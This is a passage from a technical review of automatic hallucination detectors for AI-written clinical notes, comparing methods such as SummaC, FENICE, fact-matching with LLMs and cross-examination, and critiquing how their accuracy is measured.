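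Entailment models come closer to what a checker needs. Given two short texts, they estimate the probability that the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. FactCC used a classifier trained on errors that a program generated with rules such as negating a sentence. The classifier compared a summary with the whole article at once.

In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) found that entailment models failed on sources of 50 sentences or more. In one example, a model gave a probability of 0.91 that a short article entailed a three-sentence summary, although nothing in the article supported the last sentence. Their method scores every pair of source and summary sentences for entailment, keeps the highest score for each summary sentence and averages those scores. In the example, the highest scores were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which average 0.67, and the 0.04 identifies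 the unsupported sentence.

This works when each source sentence states a complete fact, as news sentences usually do. But the doctor's question and the patient's answer are separate sentences, so SummaC would probably raise a false alarm about the chest pain. Laban and colleagues also tried two-sentence blocks, which worked about as well on news. These blocks don't overlap, so a question at the end of one would still be separated from its answer at the start of the next.

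AlignScore, from 2023, was trained on several verification tasks as well as entailment. It compares the summary with larger blocks of source text, so a question and its answer are more likely to stay together. But it gives one score for the whole summary, so a clinician with a low-scoring note wouldn't know which line to check.

*QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) compares answers instead of sentences. One model picks out nouns and names in the summary and writes a question about each. Another model answers the questions from the source, and the program counts the words each answer shares with the original noun or name. For a question about what the woman takes, the answers would be "a diuretic" from the note and "the water tablet" from the transcript, which share no meaningful words. Scialom and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that "ACL" and "Association for Computational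 Linguistics" score zero.

QuestEval also struggles with negation, because "no" is neither a noun nor a name. If the note wrongly said that the patient had chest pain, QuestEval might generate the question "Where was the pain?", find "chest" in the doctor's question and count a match. QuestEval also generates questions from the source and lowers the score if the summary can't answer them. This helps reveal omissions, but a good note would leave many of these questions unanswered, because only about half of the sentences in an ACI-Bench consultation contribute to the note.

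### FENICE and the withdrawn dose

The newest of these detectors, FENICE, fixes the problem with short answers. Scirè, Ghonim and Navigli (2024), in *FENICE*, first split the summary into atomic facts, which they call claims. The sentence about the breathless woman might become three: she has no chest pain, she takes a diuretic, and her dose is 20 mg daily. FENICE then scores each claim against every source sentence and keeps the best result:

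score of a claim = highest value of (probability of entailment − probability of contradiction)

Before finalising a claim's score, it takes the best-matching sentence and replaces references such as "the 24-years-old player" with the names they stand for. If the score is still below 0.8, it also tries passages of five consecutive sentences and the whole source. "She has no chest pain" would fail against single sentences but could pass against a passage containing both the question and the answer. The summary's score is the average over its claims.

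These longer passages made the biggest difference on news summaries. Scirè and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty summaries a detector flags and the share of sound ones it passes. Guessing scores 50%, and a basic entailment method scored 55.9%. Splitting the summary into claims added 2.9 points, replacing references with names added 2.7, and trying longer passages added 10.1.

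FENICE could still miss the withdrawn dose. Suppose the transcription software puts a full stop after "forty milligrams", and the note gives her dose as 40 mg. The sentence ending there supports the wrong dose and might score 0.93. The next sentence, "No, sorry, twenty since March", contradicts it and might score −0.90. FENICE keeps the higher score, so the correction has no effect. Because 0.93 is above 0.8, FENICE never checks the longer passage containing both sentences.

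The same rule weakens its treatment of contradictions in general. Subtracting the probability of contradiction is meant to penalise claims that conflict with the source, but the highest score is rarely negative because most sentences in a consultation are unrelated to any given claim and score about zero. A claim that contradicts the source therefore scores much the same as one that adds something the source doesn't mention.

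### What the Amazon test measured

BN and colleagues compared each detector's score for a note with N, the number of errors in it. Their measure was the Pearson correlation:

r = covariance of score and N / (standard deviation of score × standard deviation of N)

A correlation of 1 or −1 means that the scores and error counts fall exactly on a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Most detectors give better notes higher scores, so a useful detector's scores should correlate negatively with the error count. BN and colleagues report absolute values, which drop the sign.

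| Detector | Planted errors (Leave-N-Out) | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| FENICE | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| SummaC | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| AlignScore | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

A straight-line fit to FENICE's scores accounts for about 20% of the variation in N on planted errors and about 1% on natural ones. These percentages are the squared correlations.

ROUGE-1 has the highest absolute correlation for natural errors, but that probably means little. If the natural set had 100 notes, a detector whose scores were unrelated to errors would still get an absolute correlation of about 0.08 on average by chance. The actual number of notes is unpublished, so readers can't tell whether any of the four results differs from chance. They also can't tell whether ROUGE-1 gave worse notes lower or higher scores, because the sign of the correlation isn't given.

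### Why success on planted errors did not carry over

FENICE does well on planted errors partly because of how those errors were made. Leave-N-Out removes every mention of an atomic fact from the transcript, and FENICE checks a note one atomic fact at a time. After the removal, no passage in the transcript should support the matching claim in the note, so that claim's score should drop sharply.

Natural errors are often close to something that somebody said. Moramarco and colleagues sorted clinicians' comments on AI-written notes and counted 17 hallucinations in the narrow sense, such as a detail that never came up, and 34 incorrect statements, such as giving a mother's diabetes to a brother. Eighteen comments concerned a symptom that the clinician had mentioned and the patient had neither confirmed nor denied, but that the note recorded as fact. Four concerned a patient's correction that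 the note had missed. In most of these cases, a detector would find related words in the transcript, and some of them would appear to support the error.

Research on other kinds of conversation supports this. *TofuEval* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024) tested detectors on LLM-written summaries of broadcast interviews and city council meetings. The older detectors caught invented additions fairly well, but they were about ten points less accurate on summaries of a conversation's main topics than on summaries of topics it barely touched. The paper attributes this gap to the main-topic summaries containing fewer invented additions. A clinical note is mostly about the main topics of the consultation, so its errors may also be harder for these detectors to catch.

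Detectors that check news summaries for errors have a similar weakness. Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, grouped annotated news summaries by the age of the system that wrote them. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the detectors' balanced accuracy was about ten points lower for summaries from the newest systems, which made subtler mistakes, than for those from the oldest, which made obvious ones. Results on a second news collection were mixed. A detector that does well on easy errors may therefore be little help with the errors that current models make.

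Another likely reason is that FENICE reports an average, while N is a count. If FENICE gave every supported claim 1 and every unsupported claim 0, a note with 20 claims and two errors would score 0.90. A note with 60 claims and four errors would score higher, at 0.93, despite having twice as many errors.

In Leave-N-Out, the note stays the same as N changes, so each extra error lowers the average by the same amount. The natural set contains notes by four models, and the notes can differ in length. Longer notes tend to contain more errors. In the notes that Moramarco and colleagues studied, length had a correlation of 0.54 with the number of incorrect statements, which is higher than any of the four detectors achieved on BN and colleagues' natural set. The two datasets differ too much for a direct comparison, but a study that correlates detectors with error counts should always report how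 well length alone predicts those counts.

The labels changed too, because N in the natural set also counts clinical inference.

### The news summaries

To compare clinical notes with news, BN and colleagues also ran detectors on XSum, a collection of 226,711 BBC articles, each with a one-sentence summary by a journalist. AlignScore's correlation with the number of errors was 0.28, and FENICE's was 0.14. FENICE did much better on planted clinical errors, at 0.45, which is hard to explain if medical content is the main reason detectors miss errors. AlignScore's results fit that explanation better, since it did best on news.

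XSum is an unusually hard test, however. Its error labels come from *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), in which three annotators marked unsupported words in five summaries of each of 500 articles. The journalist wrote one of the five, and neural systems older than today's LLMs wrote the other four, although BN and colleagues describe the summaries as LLM-written. Depending on the system, 73% to 79% of the summaries contained an unsupported detail. So did 77% of the journalists' summaries, often because they added true background that the article left out, such as the year of an election. Other news collections contain far fewer errors.

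The detectors also did respectably at the job they were built for, separating faulty summaries from sound ones, on much the same kind of summary that gave the low correlations of 0.28 and 0.14. Tang, Goyal and colleagues' benchmark includes Maynez and colleagues' annotations among its XSum data. Scirè and colleagues report balanced accuracies on the benchmark's three XSum groups of 80.2%, 79.9% and 63.7% for AlignScore, and between 69.9% and 73.9% for FENICE.

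Maynez and colleagues' analysis also suggests that the choice of measure matters. They compared a plain entailment model with annotators' judgements of whether a summary was faithful, rather than with a count of errors. The correlation was 0.43, higher than AlignScore's 0.28, although AlignScore is the more advanced method. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Maynez and colleagues used Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings. An XSum summary is only one sentence long, so the number of errors in it can't vary much, and small differences in the count may be a poor guide to how faithful it is.

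### Rare errors

Rare errors lower a correlation even when the detector is no worse at finding them. For a detector that gives a yes-or-no answer about each note, the correlation with whether the note contains an error is:

r = (recall − false-alarm rate) × √[p(1 − p) / q(1 − q)]

Here p is the share of notes with an error, q is the share that the detector flags, and r is the correlation between flags and errors. For a detector with 80% recall and a 20% false-alarm rate, r is 0.60 if half the notes contain an error (p = 0.5, q = 0.5). If only one note in 20 does (p = 0.05, q = 0.23), r falls to 0.31, even though the detector's recall and false-alarm rate are unchanged.

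The rarity of errors can't explain the XSum results, since most of those summaries contain errors. It may not explain much of the results on the natural set either, because BN and colleagues wrote prompts to induce hallucinations. It would matter more in a test on ordinary clinic notes, particularly one that scored single sentences, since few of those sentences contain errors.

### Dialogue without medicine

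If conversation itself causes trouble for detectors, they should also struggle with non-medical conversations. *TofuEval* tests this well because its interviews and council meetings average 950 words, nearly as long as an ACI-Bench consultation. Linguists labelled 3,966 sentences from summaries of these conversations. On sentences about main topics, AlignScore's balanced accuracy was 69.2% for interviews and 61.2% for council meetings, while the simpler version of SummaC scored 66.1% and 63.9%.

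Those figures are below AlignScore's 80% on two of the XSum groups, even though the dialogues contain no medical vocabulary. But the summaries also came from newer models, and on news articles that alone can lower a detector's score. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, AlignScore scored 78.0% on summaries from the oldest systems and 53.5%, barely better than guessing, on those from the newest. Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues' results therefore show that detectors can do badly on non-medical text, but not how much of the drop comes from dialogue.

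Two earlier studies suggest that dialogue is part of the problem. *Analyzing and Evaluating Faithfulness in Dialogue Summarization* (2022) notes that the types of error in dialogue summaries can be very different from those in news summaries. *ED-FAITH* (2022) found that measures which worked well in one domain did not transfer directly to another. Further training on dialogue improved them, which suggests they were not already well suited to it.

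### Long sources and medical language

The best evidence on source length comes from *A Meta-Evaluation of Faithfulness Metrics for Long-Form Hospital-Course Summarization* (Adams, Zucker and Elhadad, 2023), in which six clinicians checked 245 sentences from AI-written summaries of 29 hospital admissions. The researchers then ran 42 variants of automatic detectors on each sentence and changed how much of the record each detector received. They compared the detectors' scores with the share of medical details in each sentence that the clinicians had marked as wrong, missing context or absent from the record.

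When the detectors received as much of the record as they could take, the average correlation was 0.09. It rose to 0.46 when they received only the best-matching source text, about one sentence on average. The summaries, errors and clinicians' labels were the same in both conditions, so the amount of source text must have caused the increase.

The effect on SOAP notes may be smaller, because the full records averaged 921 sentences and an ACI-Bench consultation averages 80. It could still be substantial, since Laban and colleagues' entailment models failed at 50 sentences. The news sources in that study averaged 23. Long sources are difficult outside medicine too. Scirè and colleagues tested detectors on summaries of stories that averaged 664 sentences, and balanced accuracy was 61.3% for AlignScore and 66.2% for FENICE.

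Giving a detector less text isn't an easy fix for dialogue, because the right passage has to be chosen first. A search for words matching "She has no chest pain" could find the doctor's question but miss the patient's "No".

Adams and colleagues also tested whether medical training helps by comparing the released versions of three detectors with versions adapted to medical text. The average correlation was 0.501 for the released versions, 0.478 for versions tuned on hospital summaries, and 0.468 for versions trained on medical text before that tuning. If unfamiliarity with medical language were the main problem, the adapted versions should have done better.

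But the AI-written summaries copied 95% of their words from the record, which made them easy to check without medical knowledge. The amount of copying in a sentence had a correlation of 0.457 with the clinicians' findings, close to the detectors' results. Medical training helped on the quarter of sentences with the least copying. One detector, BARTScore, rates how probable a language model finds a sentence, given the source. On those sentences, the original version had a correlation of 0.30. This rose to 0.42 after tuning on hospital summaries, and to 0.43 when it had also had earlier medical training.

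SOAP notes reword much of what patients say, so they are more like that last quarter. A detector that rewards copying will give a lower score to an accurate translation into medical language, and it may give a high score to an error that repeats the patient's words, such as the withdrawn dose. Medical language therefore probably contributes to the problem in SOAP notes, but we can't tell how much from BN and colleagues' test.

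### An experiment that would separate the causes

Adams and colleagues changed one thing at a time, and researchers could do the same with consultations. They would need several hundred AI-written notes with natural errors, in which clinicians had labelled every statement as supported or unsupported. The notes and labels would stay fixed while the researchers made new versions of each transcript:

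1. To test dialogue form, rewrite the conversation as a prose account that contains the same facts in the same vocabulary. "Any chest pain?" and "No" would become "She has no chest pain."
2. To test length, keep the conversation but remove passages that have no bearing on the note. A longer version could add small talk.
3. To test medical language, replace lay terms in the transcript with the terms in the note, so that "water tablet" becomes "diuretic".
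4. To see whether form and language make each other worse, change both together.

Clinicians would have to check that no rewrite had added or removed a fact, since that would change the correct labels. The researchers would set each detector's threshold on separate notes, then compare its recall and false-alarm rate across versions. The main cause would be medical language if accuracy improved most with the third version, or dialogue if it improved most with the first.

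The researchers could test the other two causes without new transcripts. They could calculate balanced accuracy and the correlation with N from the same scores to see how much the choice of measure matters. They could then remove faulty notes at random until errors were as rare as in clinics, and recalculate both measures. Balanced accuracy should stay about the same, while the correlation should fall.

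Researchers could do part of this with Leave-N-Out, where they already know which facts are missing. But the result would apply to planted errors, which have been a poor guide to natural ones.

### What replaced them

By early 2024, a large model with a simple prompt could beat these detectors on conversations. Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues made eight comparisons, split by type of conversation, type of topic, and whether the detectors judged sentences or whole summaries. GPT-4 had a higher balanced accuracy than every older detector in six of the eight. The cheaper GPT-3.5-Turbo scored lower than the best older detector in all eight, so the advantage came from the stronger model, not from prompting alone. Both models are now long out of date.

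Clinical systems from 2026 prompt an LLM where earlier researchers would have trained an entailment model. The judge in *Beyond Literal Summarization* and Piya and Beheshti's checker are both LLMs with written rules about what counts as support. An LLM can read a question, its answer and a later correction together, and developers can change the rules by editing the prompt.

Detection has also become a step in writing the summary. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) describes a loop in which a detector marks unsupported text, a model revises it, and the detector checks the new version. The loop ends when the detector finds no more unsupported text or the loop reaches a fixed limit. If the detector misses an error, the loop won't correct it.

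The older detectors still need little computing power. FENICE has about 700 million parameters, which is very small by current standards, and SummaC could check around 430 news articles a minute on a single graphics processor in 2021. BN and colleagues built their own detectors on FENICE's first step, splitting a summary into claims, and report that the LLM-based versions worked well on natural errors.

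## What splitting notes into facts and adding medical knowledge achieve

Developers can specialise a detector by training it on medical text, giving it access to a medical reference, or keeping a general model and dividing the job into smaller steps. BN and colleagues tried both smaller steps and a medically trained component on the same notes, so their results give a rough idea of what each contributes.

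### From one prompt to two lists of facts

In the simplest method, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is given the transcript and the note and reports how many hallucinations the note contains. With a slightly different prompt, the model instead lists the unsupported atomic facts, and a program counts them. Both methods ignore minor discrepancies, such as a missing surname.

The more elaborate methods divide the work. The model extracts facts from the transcript and, separately, from the note. A matching step then looks for each of the note's facts in the transcript's list, and the number left without a match is the error count. In one version, the language model does the matching by reading both lists. In the other, a much smaller model turns each fact into an embedding, and a program compares every pair by cosine similarity:

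similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two embeddings, and the result is 1 if they point in the same direction. A fact in the note counts as supported if its similarity to any fact in the transcript reaches 0.75, a threshold the team chose on a separate part of the data.

The team tried both MiniLM, a small general-purpose embedding model, and BioBERT, a larger one trained on biomedical text. They also tried looking up each of the note's facts in the full transcript instead of in the list of facts extracted from it, in case extraction had removed context that a match needed.

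Suppose a scribe writes this about the breathless woman: "No chest pain. Takes a diuretic, currently 40 mg daily. No known drug allergies." She takes 20 mg, and nobody mentioned allergies, so the draft has two errors. The matching might go like this:

| Fact from the note | Closest fact from the transcript | Language model | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has no chest pain | She has no chest pain | Supported | Supported |
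| She takes a diuretic | She takes a water tablet every morning | Supported | Depends on whether the model links the two terms |
| Her current dose is 40 mg | Her current dose is 20 mg | Unsupported | Probably supported, which is wrong |
| She has no known drug allergies | Nothing close | Unsupported | Probably unsupported |

The language model correctly flags two errors. The embedding method could also flag two, by missing the dose error and wrongly flagging the diuretic. A test that compares only the number of errors flagged would give both methods a perfect score.

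Much of the difficult work happens during extraction. The model combines the doctor's question about chest pain and the patient's "No" into one complete statement, and it leaves out the dose she stated and then took back. If it mistakenly kept "her dose is 40 mg" in the transcript's list of facts, the matching step would accept a note that gave that dose.

### How much the steps helped

The table shows each method's correlation with the number of errors in a note. The margins are standard deviations.

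| Method | Natural errors | Planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt, count errors | 0.19 ± 0.06 | 0.34 |
| One prompt, list errors | 0.23 ± 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Match two lists of facts, language model | 0.36 ± 0.11 | 0.43 |
| Match two lists of facts, BioBERT | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Match two lists of facts, MiniLM | 0.32 ± 0.10 | 0.43 |
| Look up facts in full transcript, language model | 0.16 ± 0.10 | 0.22 |
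| Look up facts in full transcript, BioBERT | 0.20 ± 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Look up facts in full transcript, MiniLM | 0.19 ± 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Match whole sentences, BioBERT | 0.15 ± 0.06 | 0.23 |
| Match whole sentences, MiniLM | 0.22 ± 0.05 | 0.30 |

On natural errors, matching two lists of facts scored at least twice as high as any older detector, none of which exceeded 0.16. It had no such advantage on planted errors, where FENICE, one of the older detectors, scored 0.45.

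These figures are very uncertain. Two standard deviations either side of 0.36 gives a range from 0.14 to 0.58. The language model gained 0.13 by matching facts instead of listing errors in one prompt, but the standard deviation of that difference would also be about 0.13 if the two results were independent. The methods ran on the same notes, so the uncertainty in the difference may be smaller, but the paper doesn't report it. The paper gives BioBERT's margin as 0.00, which is probably a misprint, because the margin for the same method on high-severity errors is 0.12.

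Even the best result, 0.37, accounts for only about 14% of the variation in errors between notes. Some of the unexplained variation may come from clinical inferences being labelled as errors.

BioBERT's medical training seems to have contributed very little. Replacing MiniLM with BioBERT raised the correlation by 0.05 when matching facts and 0.01 when searching the transcript, but lowered it by 0.07 when matching whole sentences, an average change close to zero. Matching facts instead of sentences raised the correlation by 0.10 with MiniLM and 0.22 with BioBERT. Nearly all the gain therefore seems to have come from reorganising the task, though these figures are uncertain.

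Medical knowledge may still be useful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which already had a good deal of medical knowledge, extracted the facts for both embedding models. MiniLM was also designed to compare sentences, unlike BioBERT, so medical training might help more in a model built for that task. The sentence and fact methods are also hard to compare because the first seems to report the share of sentences with a match, while the second reports a count. This gives the fact method an advantage if longer notes contain more errors. Both language-model methods use counts, so this doesn't affect the 0.13 difference between them.

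### Why the full transcript did worse

BN and colleagues expected the full transcript to help, and suggest that a list of facts works better because it gives the matching step less to search. Their results on news point to a more specific reason, which is that extraction joins a patient's answer, such as "No", to the question that gives it meaning. On XSum, embeddings did better when they searched the full article (0.24 for both models) than a list of facts extracted from it (0.13 for MiniLM and 0.16 for BioBERT). A news sentence usually states a complete fact already, so extraction adds little and may lose detail.

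This fits with dialogue being part of why general-purpose detectors struggle. It doesn't explain why the language model also did badly with the full transcript, scoring 0.16, since it can read a question and its answer together.

### What extraction gets wrong

The team reports that its prompts often failed to produce atomic facts, so the detectors counted too few errors. If the model extracts "she takes 40 mg of furosemide for high blood pressure" as one fact, and both the dose and the reason are wrong, the detector counts one error instead of two. Correlation is a poor measure of this undercounting, because a detector that found exactly half the errors in every note would still have a perfect correlation of 1.

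Mistakes in the list of facts taken from the transcript have the opposite effect. If the patient said she had no allergies and the model left that off the list, the detector would find no match for an accurate line in the note and raise a false alarm.

*FactEHR* (2024) shows how to test extraction separately. It used four language models to split 2,168 clinical notes into facts, producing 8,665 lists. It then checked whether the note entails each fact, which catches invented facts, and whether the list entails each sentence of the note, which catches missing ones. Neither check catches facts that should have been split further, because a list that copied the note's sentences would pass both.

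### Medical dictionaries and written error categories

A medical reference could help a detector recognise that two terms mean the same thing. *Beyond Literal Summarization* argues that a judge may need more knowledge of terminology, diagnoses and drugs than a language model reliably has.

*Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* compared two detectors in its revision loop. The first, MedCAT, links medical terms in the source and the summary to concepts in a biomedical ontology (a structured catalogue of concepts and their relations) and flags concepts that appear in only one of the two texts. The second was a language model prompted with categories of clinical error, such as unsupported conditions, procedures, medicines and dates.

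Llama 3.1 8B, a small general model, wrote discharge instructions for patients from clinicians' accounts of their hospital stays. Clinicians who didn't know which method had produced each text then counted the errors:

| Method | Unsupported | Contradicted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| Revised without a detector | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| Revised with MedCAT | 24 | 1 | 25 |
| Revised with written categories | 17 | 5 | 22 |
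| After training on MedCAT-guided revisions | 7 | 8 | 15 |

Revision without a detector removed most of the contradictions but introduced new unsupported statements. Revision with either detector gave better results. The detector using written categories did at least as well as the one using the ontology, although the difference of three errors could be due to chance.

For the last row, the researchers trained the model to write texts like the revised ones rather than its first drafts, so it no longer needed the loop. Unsupported statements fell by two-thirds, but there were as many contradictions as in the first drafts, possibly because MedCAT detects a missing concept more easily than one used wrongly in the summary. For example, a program that compared only concepts would accept "asthma" in the Assessment of the invented consultation.

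The paper doesn't report either detector's recall or false-alarm rate, so the experiment shows that the flags helped a model revise, but not how many errors the detectors caught. The source text was also prose written by clinicians, so the experiment didn't test the detectors on conversation, which is more difficult.

When the researchers trained the same model directly on discharge instructions written by clinicians, the error count rose to 57. Clinicians use information that isn't in the hospital-stay account when they write these instructions, so the model may have learned to add details that its source didn't support.

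### Cross-examining the note

Another way to organise the check is to turn the note into questions. Kanithi, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *MEDIC*, a set of tests for medical language models, call their version cross-examination. A language model writes questions from the transcript and, separately, from the note, and every question must have the answer "yes" in the text it came from. The model then answers each set from the other text with "yes", "no" or "I don't know". For clinical notes, this gives three scores:

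- Consistency falls when the transcript can't answer a question from the note, which suggests an addition.
- Coverage falls when the note can't answer a question from the transcript, which suggests an omission.
- Conformity falls when the note answers "no" to a question from the transcript, which suggests a contradiction.

This avoids QuestEval's trouble with synonyms, because a question like "Does the patient take a diuretic?" can be answered with just "yes". Requiring "yes" also makes the answers more consistent. In an earlier test by the same group, 99.4% of such questions got the same answer when the model checked them again. When the group also allowed "no" and "I don't know", 22.3% of the "I don't know" answers changed to "yes".

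However, the Consistency score can miss errors that the transcript contradicts. Suppose the note wrongly gives the woman's dose as 40 mg, and the model generates the question "Is her current dose 40 mg?" The answer based on the transcript is "no", but Consistency counts only "I don't know" answers, so the score doesn't fall. Conformity can catch this error, but only if one of the questions generated from the transcript is about the dose.

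The number of questions also limits which errors the method can catch. *Cross-Examination Framework* (2026), the group's paper on the general method, recommends ten per document as a balance between stability and cost. If one of a note's 40 facts is wrong, ten questions about different facts chosen at random have a 25% chance of covering it. That may be enough to compare two models' average quality over many notes, but a doctor about to sign a note needs every line checked.

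Most of the evidence that cross-examination finds real errors comes from outside clinical notes. On annotated news summaries, its results matched human labels for errors of meaning 78.4% of the time. One clinician scored answers to 73 open-ended medical questions, and the model judges' average scores were mostly within one point of the clinician's on a five-point scale. On ACI-Bench, Kanithi and colleagues report only that cross-examination scores barely correlate with ROUGE or BERTScore. Because ROUGE and BERTScore are poor measures of accuracy, this low correlation doesn't show that cross-examination is a good one.

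### Checklists from clinicians' complaints

Zhou, Giorgi and colleagues (2025), from Abridge and the University of Chicago, based the questions in *From Feedback to Checklists* on about 7,700 comments that clinicians using an AI scribe had written about the Assessment and Plan sections of its notes. GPT-4o turned the comments into 97 yes-or-no questions, and the team removed duplicates and questions that didn't apply to every visit.

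They then tested whether a language model judge could apply the remaining 50 questions. For each question, a model rewrote ten acceptable notes so that they should fail, and the team dropped the question if the judge caught fewer than seven. One dropped question asked whether the section avoided "unnecessary and speculative language", which is close to what a judge would need to recognise under a strict standard. The rewriting may have been at fault, as nobody checked it. From the 40 questions left, the team chose 25 that covered the comments with little overlap.

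The finished checklist predicted with 70% accuracy whether a clinician had given a note one star or five. Ten questions that GPT-4o had written without seeing any comments reached 62%, the same as always guessing one star, because 1,113 of the 1,793 ratings were one star. The predictions used the clinicians' comments instead of the notes themselves, so the result shows that the questions reflect what clinicians like and dislike, but not that a judge can use them to find errors.

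A more relevant test used ACI-Bench notes that the team had damaged by deleting, shuffling or inserting text. Scores on the checklist fell about two and a half times as much as scores on the generic questions. But most of the checklist's 25 questions are about completeness and organisation, such as whether the section uses bullet points where appropriate. Two cover the accuracy of medication details, and one covers confusion between the patient's statements and the doctor's recommendations. A well-organised note with one invented drug could pass nearly all of them, so the checklist is better suited to measuring a scribe's overall quality than to finding unsupported statements.

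### Training a detector on medical errors

General medical training doesn't reliably make a model a better judge. In *CLExEval* (2026), a study of clinical reasoning by language models, the medically trained judge was the most likely to approve answers that humans had marked as failures. Training a model on examples of medical errors has shown more promise.

In *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1 8B on Assessment and Plan sections with planted errors. The model estimates the probability that each sentence is correct, that each medical problem is described correctly, and that the section is complete. Multiplying these probabilities gives a score for the whole note. A clinician could see which sentence scored badly, but the overall score falls as a note gets longer. Ten probabilities of 0.95 multiply to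 0.60, and 20 multiply to 0.36.

On 80 ACI-Bench consultations, the trained model picked the error-free note over faulty ones 98.8% of the time, compared with 93.8% for Gemini Pro 1.5, a much larger model that was only prompted. The difference is four consultations. The researchers planted the test errors in the same way as the training errors, which probably helped the trained model. When choosing among three notes, the trained model picked the one physicians preferred 56.2% of the time, compared with 50.0% for Gemini and 33% for guessing.

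Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025), in *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*, tested several models before and after training. To make the training examples, GPT-4o wrote a clean version and a damaged version of each text, then graded both for errors. The researchers kept an example only if the grades agreed well enough with the damage requested:

agreement = 1 − [c² + (d − t)² + (d − c − t)²] / 6

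Here t is the level of damage requested, from 0 for none to 1 for dangerous, and c and d are the grades for the clean and damaged versions. The cut-off was 0.9. If the researchers asked for moderate damage (0.67) and GPT-4o graded it as low (0.33), agreement would still be 0.96, so the filter lets through examples that are wrong by one level.

The test included 85 AI-written Assessment and Plan sections based on ACI-Bench conversations. Most contained errors that the researchers had requested. Physicians graded each section's risk on a four-level scale, and the table shows how well the models matched those grades, measured by average F1.

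| Model | Prompt only | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 0.62 | 0.67 |

The two Llama models improved greatly but remained well behind GPT-4o, which was only given a prompt. Qwen3-4B got worse on these notes, although its average over all the medical tasks improved. The training examples were medication questions, patients' queries and radiology reports, not consultations, so the other four models' gains carried over from different kinds of text. GPT-4o Mini improved enough to beat the larger GPT-4o, but with 85 notes, differences of five or ten points could be partly chance. Chance could also partly explain why MedGemma, a medically trained model, scored 0.60 while the general model of the same size and family scored 0.55 (neither was trained on the error examples).

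Training can also change which mistakes a detector makes without making it more accurate. Aali and colleagues measured how well GPT-4o separated safe texts from unsafe ones across all 840 texts in the study. Training lowered its false-alarm rate from 13.9% to 9.4%, but it also lowered recall from 83.5% to 79.2%, and overall accuracy hardly changed. A clinic that cared most about missed errors might prefer the untrained version.

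Abridge had far more data than either academic study for its detector, which had 97% recall against GPT-4o's 82%. HLTH (2025), a healthcare events company, reports that Abridge trained it on more than 50,000 examples and tested it on more than 10,000 consultations. But the benchmark is private, and without a false-alarm rate, the detector's real advantage remains unclear.

*Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) reports a larger gap outside clinical notes, in mental-health chatbot replies. Prompted GPT judges found only 9.3% of the hallucinations and had an F1 of 0.17, while a detector that drew on human experts' knowledge had an F1 of 0.72. The researchers attribute the judges' poor results to a lack of guidance about the domain, not to model size.

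The studies of clinical notes mostly compared trained detectors with prompted GPT-4o and Gemini Pro 1.5, both from 2024. A trained detector that beat those models by a few points could easily do worse than a current general model.

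## Whether stronger general language models close the gap

A hospital could skip trained detectors and ask a current general model to check the draft note against the transcript. General models keep improving without any effort from the hospital, while a trained detector does not change after training. BN and colleagues got weak results from a single prompt, but they used a model from 2024.

### Errors that medical knowledge can catch

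Some of the best evidence for general models comes from MEDEC, a collection of 3,848 clinical texts that grew out of a 2024 research competition. Each text is either correct or contains one wrong sentence about a diagnosis, a treatment, a drug, patient management or the organism causing an infection. Some texts come from medical exam questions and others from real hospital notes at the University of Washington. Annotators planted the errors in both. In one example, a person with an overactive enzyme is wrongly diagnosed with homocystinuria instead of gout.

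*Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill, 2026) tested whether models could tell if each text contained an error, and also used a program called GEPA to improve the prompt. GEPA runs a prompt on training examples, has a model rewrite it based on the mistakes, and keeps versions that do better. The table compares the results with those of two doctors and an older model from the original MEDEC paper.

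| Reviewer | Accuracy, all test texts | Accuracy, hospital notes |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | 79.6% | 76.0% |
| Doctor 2 | 71.6% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5, improved prompt | 78.5% | 72.9% |
| GPT-5, standard prompt | 66.9% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard prompt | 65.8% | 71.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, standard prompt | 70.2% | 75.0% |

With the improved prompt, GPT-5 nearly matched the better doctor overall, without any medical training. But when all three models had the standard prompt, the newer ones did not beat the older one, so better instructions helped more than using a newer model. On hospital notes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than even GPT-5 with the improved prompt.

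MEDEC is seriously limited as a test of note checking because its texts come without transcripts. A model can use medical knowledge to reject "homocystinuria", but not to detect that nobody examined the patient for masses. *MedErrBench* (2026), a newer collection in English, Chinese and Arabic, also criticises MEDEC for covering only one language and few kinds of error.

*Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (Fatehi, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2026) uses Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general model given detailed instructions, to check SOAP notes against transcripts. The model splits each section into atomic facts, tests them against the transcript, looks for missing information and checks that the sections agree. It doesn't count routine negative findings or ordinary wording about possible diagnoses as fabrications.

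In a test by Fatehi and colleagues, who work for the health services company Optum, a small model wrote notes for 250 synthetic consultations and revised the sections that the checker flagged. The pass rate rose from 26.8% for first drafts to 83.2% after up to five rounds of revision, and critical hallucinations fell from 26 to six. However, the same tool flagged the faults and assessed the revisions, so the test can't show how many errors the checker missed. The researchers acknowledge that passing is not the same as clinical correctness.

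### Five hundred pairs of notes

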